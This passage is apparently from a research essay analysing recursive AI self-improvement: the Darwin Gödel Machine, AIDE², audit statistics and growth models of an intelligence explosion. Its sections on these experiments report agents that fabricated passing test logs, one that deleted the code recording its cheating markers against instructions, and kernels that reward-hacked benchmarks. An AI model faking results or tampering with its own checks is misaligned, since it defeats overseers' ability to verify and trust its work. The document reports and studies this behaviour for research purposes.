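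Its scoring system had a serious flaw, though. One rule made no important discoveries but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made one, so its usefulness score soon approached the maximum. This kind of reward hacking does more damage in a program that rewrites itself. If the highest-scoring rules help to write new ones, a worthless rule with a high score can spoil later changes too.

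The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design in 2003, the Gödel machine. It exists only in theory. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it, the machine contains a proof searcher, which looks for mathematical proofs about the machine's own code. The machine replaces its code p with new code p′ only after proving that

E[U | switch to p′] > E[U | keep p]

where U is the score the machine is supposed to maximise and E is the expected value. Keeping p leaves the machine free to find a better change later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. EURISKO's worthless rule could not have passed this test, provided that U measured real discoveries.

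Proving that a self-modification will help is out of practical reach because nobody can supply the premises. Suppose a coding agent considers giving itself a tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect depends on the underlying model's training and on the task, and that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need exact statements about what a model with billions of weights will write when it has the tool, and about which tasks will come up. A better theorem prover wouldn't solve this, since it can only derive what follows from its premises. It could prove that a rewritten sorting function still sorts correctly, but not that the testing tool will help the agent fix more bugs.

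### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere replaced the proof with a programming test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The language model inside the agent never changes. The system tries 80 times to make a new agent and archives every one that works.

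Each new agent has a parent, which the system draws at random from the archive. Agent i gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the share of test tasks it solves and nᵢ is the number of working agents it has already produced. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
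| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

The rule favours good agents that the system has neglected, much as ERA's does, and even the weakest agent keeps some chance.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the log of a task the parent failed, chooses one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and that copy is the child. In the main experiment, each child first attempted ten tasks, and the system discarded it if it could no longer edit code. About half of the children passed this check. They then attempted 50 more tasks, and the most promising attempted a total of 200.

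Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to resolve real problem reports from Python projects, and in Polyglot, it has to solve programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the search used, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improved agent solved 30.7% and the original 14.2%, so the gain was almost a third smaller. The SWE-bench figures also come from tasks that the search used, so they may be inflated too.

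A programmer would recognise the changes as sensible. Agents became able to view part of a file and replace a single passage, to try a task several times and pick the best attempt, and to take earlier attempts into account. The agent from the SWE-bench run also did well on another benchmark and with another model. It solved 28.9% of Polyglot, and with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the original agent with that model. The improvements from the Polyglot run were less general. That run's agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Polyglot only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

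Zhang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive of earlier agents mattered most, because without it one bad edit hindered every later one. It also let the search keep building on a line of agents whose scores had temporarily dropped. The best agent on SWE-bench came from a line whose scores had dropped twice.

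The experiment comes closest to measuring agents' ability to improve other agents when it compares the full system with a version in which the original agent made every edit. Letting the new agents do the editing added about ten points on both benchmarks and raised the share of child agents that could still edit code from 33% to 51%. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain. But the full system also cost more to run on SWE-bench, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor.

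Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* treats a better coding score as proof that an agent has become better at improving itself, on the grounds that editing an agent is itself a coding task. That is plausible for carrying out an edit, but the model o1 decided which edit to make, and o1 didn't change during the run. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) also casts doubt on the assumption, citing evidence from self-modifying coding agents that an agent's own score can diverge from its descendants' scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

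Some agents also faked results. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a test command and a page of passing results without running anything. The invented log stayed in the text it was working from, so it later treated its changes as tested. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ran the system again with a new score that used special markers in the agent's log to detect invented tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after two edits by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite being instructed not to change them.

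Like EURISKO's rule, that agent raised its score by changing the records used to calculate it. The researchers noticed because the archive preserves every edit. They had also hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see that code.

### AIDE²: an agent graded on AI research

Fixing bugs is only part of AI research. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco therefore graded agents on AI research tasks in AIDE², which they presented in September 2026. It consists of one search inside another. In the inner loop, an agent repeatedly edits the code for a task to raise a public score, then submits one solution. The tasks include training models, writing heuristics for hard puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent's grade is

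g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a submits for task t, and rₜ is its score on data the agent has never seen. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers calls to the language model and the cost of running the solutions.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The system keeps the rewrite only if g rises. The hidden scores mattered because about a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and then rejected had beaten the best agent on the public scores.

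The system accepted seven of the 99 rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Over eight days of unattended work, the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which its staff had spent two years developing. The starting agent was a cut-down version of an older Weco agent, and about 60% of the rise only brought it level with the production agent. The production agent also wrote all the rewrites, using a stronger language model than the agents it was rewriting used.

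Seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem, because some changes set records by luck, as in autoresearch. If only chance were at work, the first rewrite would have a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the second a one-in-three chance, and so on. Chen and colleagues calculate the expected number of acceptances as

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites, no more than chance would produce. If the grades varied only by chance, the best of the 100 would exceed the first by 2.5 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 0.03 could explain the whole rise from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.007 as noise, which suggests that the true standard deviation is smaller, but the grades alone can't confirm that.

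Much better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (contest optimization problems) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench Lite (data-science competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
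| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests, so the system had found real improvements. It was clearly ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench and roughly level with it on MLE-Bench Lite and FML-Bench. Its lead in weather forecasting was large but is based on only three runs of one task. None of the selection tasks resembled that problem, yet both new agents found nearly the same solution in every run. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run.

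Progress may have slowed by the end. Between step 47 and step 85, only the ALE-Bench score rose clearly. The others stayed about the same or fell slightly, even though the system accepted two more rewrites.

Some of the gains came from fixing an obvious weakness. The starting agent put its entire history into many of its prompts, which grew until some runs crashed. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were about seven times shorter on MLE-Bench Lite and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. Shorter prompts leave room for more experiments on a fixed budget. The final agent also alternates between five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, so that it doesn't keep refining one idea. Another new rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but it didn't change any choices in the outside tests.

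In one rewrite, the agent repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was legitimate, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent could have exploited the fault instead. But the repair may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research, and an agent that can repair its scoring can presumably also corrupt it.

The reward-hacking result is more encouraging. Srikanth and colleagues tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a real training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in the isolated test but crashed in training or lost over half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was also 39%, so the final agent did better than it in only about three cases. The drop from 55% is more convincing,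 especially since the system never selected agents for avoiding reward hacking. But the final agent still produced misleading results in almost a third of the cases.

### A new agent in the rewriting role

The rewriting agent stayed fixed in the main run, so the rise in g shows only that this agent produced better agents. In the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from step 47 do the rewriting instead. Self-improvement could start to accelerate only if a discovered agent ran the loop better than the agent that discovered it.

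Both rewriters began with the same agent to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, so the discovered agent may have needed fewer attempts. Srikanth and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because results varied considerably between runs.

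The test also lacked a useful comparison, because nobody gave the original starting agent the rewriting job. If that agent had done much worse than the agent from step 47, the loop would have improved its agents' rewriting, even though they had only caught up with the human-built agent. If it had done equally well, the five rewrites accepted by step 47 would not have improved this ability.

A ceiling on grades could also have hidden a difference. The main run ended at 0.778, almost the same as both averages in the ignition test. If the tasks left little room for higher grades, a better rewriter might have reached that level sooner but could not have finished much higher.

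According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, some other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let the agent edit the procedure that proposes changes. This removes one fixed part of the process, but an agent can edit that procedure without improving it.

### How often researchers test improving ability

Chen and colleagues searched for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to October 17, 2026. They found 114 that reported building and testing a system in which AI helps to propose and keep improvements, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of the 90, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of those 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting points with equal budgets.

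| Comparison reported | Papers claiming a better improver |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, equal budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, budgets not stated to be equal | 3 |
| A full run with a changing improver against one with a fixed improver | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Only 22% of the 90 papers ran the complete loop two or more times and tested the results on tasks that weren't used to develop it. A language model did much of the coding of papers for this audit, and when it disagreed with a human coder on a random sample, a third reader nearly always agreed with the human. The figures for improver comparisons are more trustworthy because an independent coder checked every paper that claimed a better improver. The search also missed work that didn't use the phrase it looked for, but a separate set of 20 well-known studies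 showed a similar pattern.

Zhang and colleagues compared a changing improver with a fixed one, but the comparison does not settle whether the changing improver got better at improving, because the two runs soon contain different agents to improve. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver will raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If the old improver works on the first system and the new improver on the second, the new one appears far better, although the two are equally good. More runs of the same kind would not correct this error.

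On balance, the few proper comparisons suggest real gains. Chen and colleagues describe a test of MetaRSI, a 2026 system, in which the original improver and an updated version each worked on a copy of the same agent, with equal budgets. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI system can produce a better improver, though it covers only one update. In STOP, an earlier system, the improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5. In a third study, MASS, one model served as agent, judge and improver. Model judges reported gains, but results were flat on two benchmarks that ran the code.

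*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of how far an agent's gains carry over to tasks it did not practise on. It tests three methods of self-improvement on six games, giving 18 comparisons at each level of difficulty. One method keeps a growing book of advice, another edits the agent's prompts, tools and harness, and the third is Hyperagents. As in RSI Arena, the score for each comparison is the share of the gap to a reference score that the agent closed.

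| Test after practice | Comparisons with a gain |
| --- | --- |
| Replays of tasks from practice | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game needing the same main ability | 9 of 18 |

The agents usually improved at the game they had practised, but they improved only about half the time at a second game that called for the same main ability. With all three methods, agents got better at Sweepmine after practising Hero, but worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine. Some of these tests used only five tasks, so the individual results are noisy.

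These comparisons are between products rather than improvers, but they still weaken the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, because rewriting an agent is a different task from those the system uses to select agents. Rewriting an agent is more similar to fixing bugs than one game is to another, so the gains may well carry over, but someone has to measure whether they do.

### An experiment that would settle it

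A decisive test would take three agents from one line of self-improvement, say the starting agent, one from the middle of the run and the final one, and give each the same rewriting job. AIDE² would be a good system to use because it already keeps the rewriting agent separate from the agent it rewrites. Some made-up results show what the swap reveals:

| Agent doing the rewriting | Points added to an early system | Points added to a late system |
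| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 4 | 1 |
| Final agent | 6 | 2 |

Together, the four results show that the final agent is the better improver on both systems and that the late system is harder to improve. An ordinary run would include only two of these results, the starting agent adding 4 points to the early system and, later, the final agent adding 2 to the late one. From those two alone, progress would appear to be slowing because the improver had got worse.

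In a fair test, the rewriting agents would need the same language model and the same total budget, counting failed attempts. They should work on identical copies of several systems, including some from outside their own lineage. If every system came from that lineage, the final agent could copy features of its own code into an early ancestor and get credit for discoveries made before the test. Chen and colleagues similarly excluded one published comparison because the improver had inherited notes containing parts of the solutions.

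The researchers would then score the resulting agents on tasks kept sealed during selection and hard enough that a better agent could score higher. Where possible, they should score by running code, since a language model judge may share the errors of the model that guided the rewriting. Further runs with shuffled feedback would show how much of the apparent progress comes from selecting agents that scored well by luck.

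The number of runs matters as much as the design. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rewriting agents, each needs roughly

n = 16 × (s / d)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation of the results between runs. With three runs each, as in the ignition test, the difference would have to be more than twice s. With 16 runs each, a difference equal to s would be enough. Three agents would then need 48 runs, or about $1.1 million if each run cost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. That is a lot for a small company, and Srikanth and colleagues call further trials "prohibitively costly". It is also about 1% of the price of a $100 million training run, so the largest AI companies could easily afford it.

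If the final agent beat the starting agent on most of the systems, including the unrelated ones, rewriting itself would have made the agent better at improving systems. The middle agent would help to show whether that ability was still growing. If the middle agent already had nearly all of the final agent's lead over the starting agent, the ability would have risen and then levelled off.

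## Would each generation arrive faster than the last?

In the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, AI systems' skill at improving AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, so each advance takes less time than the last. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows down, even though every generation is better than the one before. Economists have an equation for comparing these two effects, and several researchers have fitted it to AI. Some of their estimates imply that progress would speed up, and others that it would slow down. Even the estimates that imply a speed-up might not hold if research needs more chips as well as more researchers.

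### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a given set of chips can do with the best current methods. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computing, A doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let R stand for research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, human or artificial. In a model that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, efficiency rises at the speed

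dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed only 1.41 times, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total.

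Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The usual way to express this is the ratio r = λ/β, with 1 as the dividing line.

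Take β = 1. If r is 1.5, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.5, so a doubling of A makes growth 1.41 times as fast and the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.5), and each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
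| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 16 days | 12 months | 23 years |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

The first column makes the arithmetic easy but exaggerates the effect. It needs λ = 1.5, so doubling a team would nearly triple its speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that λ is at most 1. Within that limit, r could be 1.5 if, for example, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5. Each doubling would then take 0.84 times as long as the last, and the first ten doublings would take about five years.

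If the pattern in the first column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is impossible. The twentieth doubling would have to happen in about twelve hours, but training a new system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson (2025) acknowledge in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Software efficiency also has a ceiling, because any task needs a minimum number of operations and a chip can carry out only so many per second. Some ceilings are close, and Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double.

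So r cannot stay above 1 indefinitely, and a real explosion would be a period of accelerating progress followed by a slowdown. How much it matters depends on how far away the limits are, which Davidson and Houlden (2025) model as a separate quantity in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* If there were room for only two doublings, hardly anyone outside the industry would notice, whereas ten would make the same chips about a thousand times as productive.

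### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate r from the past without knowing λ or β. When A grows at a steady percentage, R^λ must be growing exactly as fast as A^β, so

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues examined industries from agriculture to semiconductors. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the evidence, steady progress in such industries takes an ever-increasing amount of research. This shows that β is above 0, but not that r is below 1, which would rule out an explosion, because better seeds don't produce more agricultural scientists, whereas more efficient AI software would produce more AI researchers.

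The estimates for software are mostly close to 1. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with those of Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and two other groups, Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
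| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Chess programs and image classifiers are also imperfect stand-ins for language models.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how fast the efficiency of language models has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover the whole process. If research effort triples every year, efficiency growth of 1.5 times a year gives r = ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37, which would mean that progress fizzles out rapidly. Growth of 3 times a year gives r = 1, and growth of 10 times gives r = 2.1, which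 would mean an explosion.

The measure of research effort is also doubtful. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at the leading companies, about 2.3 times a year, but those companies' computing power was growing even faster. If the extra chips produced some of the past gains, this calculation overstates what the researchers achieved alone, and r would be lower without further growth in chips.

Estimates based on past progress may also be too optimistic about the future. Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. But earlier gains also seemed easy only after somebody had found them. Given these estimates, r could be above or below 1, and the result for chess or vision should not persuade anyone who has other reasons to disagree.

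### How strong the loop is now

The equation assumes that AI does all the research, but it doesn't yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more productive researchers become each time the models improve. They measure the models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score like the one METR used at Anthropic.

On that index, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which works out at roughly 15% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If Claude made researchers four times as productive over that time, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain was

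4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and the lower estimates in METR's wider survey, of 1.4 to 2 times as much value, would give only 2% to 4%.

By this calculation the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but that may change. Reaching 15% per point over the same 16 points would have taken about a ninefold gain in productivity. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up behind METR's later findings was tenfold, but it refers to newer models, which have also gained more points. An average over 16 points would also hide any recent rise. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't usually give scarce chips to a tool that isn't helping, though the share of computing that agents use doesn't measure what they achieve.

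### The slowest part of the work

Automating most of a job speeds it up less than people tend to expect. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the limit. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 remain, and the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold.

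The limit on the speedup rises with p, the share of the work AI can do. It is 20 times if p is 95% and 100 times if p is 99%. People who expect an explosion think AI will soon take over the remaining work, while others think that work is different in kind from the rest.

Tadepalli tries to measure how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking, using METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. A human share of 20% would fall to 8% after one doubling and to 3.2% after two, which would raise Amdahl's limit from 5 to about 12 and then 31. If the number of chips stayed fixed, the doublings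 would come more slowly, because less than half of the past growth in time horizons came from better software.

This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software and research problems. The agents that wrote rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues had plenty of budget left but failed because of poor judgement. If poor judgement is the obstacle, a longer time horizon may not remove it.

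Amdahl's law may also be too strict, since it treats the parts of research as fixed proportions. Plentiful experiments can sometimes make up for a shortage of good ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one thing can replace another, and fixed proportions mean σ = 0. In Tadepalli's model, with people free to concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, the most that unlimited AI labour could speed up research is

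(human share)^(−1/(1−σ))

With a human share of 20%, this gives 5 when σ is 0, the same as Amdahl's limit. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, it gives 62. No one has measured σ for AI research, and the 0.61 comes from models of the wider economy.

Tadepalli concludes that an explosion will happen only if efficiency grows fast enough to supply ever more AI researchers and the share of work that only people can do shrinks fast enough to keep those AI researchers busy. More AI researchers would not help with work beyond their ability, just as no number of first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher. Each condition holds if its return exceeds 1, and Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs.

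Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. It depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training, both of which are possible obstacles. The model is more useful for showing which measurement matters. None of the draws led to an explosion when efficiency growth was in its slowest fifth, while 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth.

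Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on that step alone can't make the whole process twice as efficient. Agents do best on steps that software can check, so early progress on those steps could be very fast and still be weak evidence about the others.

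### Can more researchers make up for fixed computing?

AI researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. A company with a fixed number of chips could run more and more AI researchers as software improved, but they would have to share the same chips for experiments. Whether that matters again depends on σ, this time between labour and research computing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a standard formula. With equal weights it is

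R = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research computing and L is labour. Suppose both start at 1, and K never changes:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | about 3,200 |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as research advances (β below 0). A constant team of human researchers would then also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, there is no such limit, and an explosion again depends on whether r exceeds 1.

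To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily use chips in place of people will buy many more chips per employee. In data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6% more research computing per employee. Their estimate of σ is therefore 2.58, which means labour and computing are good substitutes.

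They then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, since results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. The best models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. With this assumption, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

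The data can't settle which assumption is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went into final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second one badly wrong.

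Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the shortage. Better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so the same chips should run more of them as software improves. This works if an experiment of a given size stays informative, but not if useful experiments have to keep up with the best models. In that case, a better algorithm improves the experiment and the final model equally, and the number of full-size experiments that fit on the chips stays the same.

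Learning more from small experiments could ease the shortage of computing. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a run a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems doing research would be no better than people at such predictions. If they were much better, computing would be less of an obstacle, even with a low σ.

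A company could help settle the matter by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive and were still asking companies to run such an experiment, which could use AI agents as the extra labour to save money. They also suggested asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but they would cost almost nothing to collect.

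Assuming a fixed number of chips is reasonable over a few months, but companies keep buying more. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which help to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this slower loop could produce an acceleration even if software alone couldn't. But the loop depends on factories, power stations and public consent, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

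### Who expects an explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. He defines an explosion as AI systems using a fixed pool of chips and data so much better that they fit roughly ten years of progress into six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. They compared their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November podcast.

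Erdil objects that the available evidence doesn't justify high confidence in such a long run of improvements. This fits the chess estimate of r in the table above, which Erdil helped produce. Kokotajlo thinks that companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. In that case, he thinks, current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly.

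The gap between them is smaller than it sounds, since both think the chance is high enough to need a plan. Erdil's view has also changed. A 2025 interview with Patel opened with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", and Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. Other forecasts vary as widely. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's prediction covers only automation, and a fully automated process could still slow down.

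The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the argument for an explosion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems without showing that they can ask deep questions or found new fields. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians care about understanding. AI companies mostly care whether a method works, so the systems' persistence and ability to connect ideas from different areas should be worth more to them than to mathematicians.

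A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that turning vague aims into scores that nobody can game is most of the job. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. People have often developed a method for one score and found that it worked elsewhere, as with the transformer, which was first built for translation.

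Patel is probably right that much of AI research has usable scores, and AIDE² found real improvements by following some. But even an easily defined score can take a lot of compute to obtain. Checking a proof takes very little, whereas finding out whether a training method makes a large model learn video games faster requires training a large model. The comparison with mathematics therefore holds best if small experiments are a good guide to large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's two results conflict on whether they are.

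The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will lead to an explosion. Responding to Anthropic's chart of the work that Claude leads, he argued that delegating tasks, automating a process and making faster progress are separate achievements. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They deliver somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is unclear and the companies still need engineers. He expects the same in research, where AI will do any task that people can specify and people will do the hard-to-define work in between.

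Software companies are a useful but imperfect precedent. Their products don't write the next version, so the companies lack the feedback in the growth equation. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is also some evidence that AI help can speed up progress, but it is much weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising.

### What would tell the views apart

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop for people on both sides. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants kept talking past each other because they imagined automation differently, and describe four possibilities:

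| Possibility | Automation | Pace of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosion | Reaches all of the work | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | Keeps increasing | Levels off early, because each advance does too little to produce the next |
| Amdahl's law | Stops at certain kinds of work | Held to the speed of the work that people still do |
| Expanding pie | Keeps increasing, but new human tasks keep appearing | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

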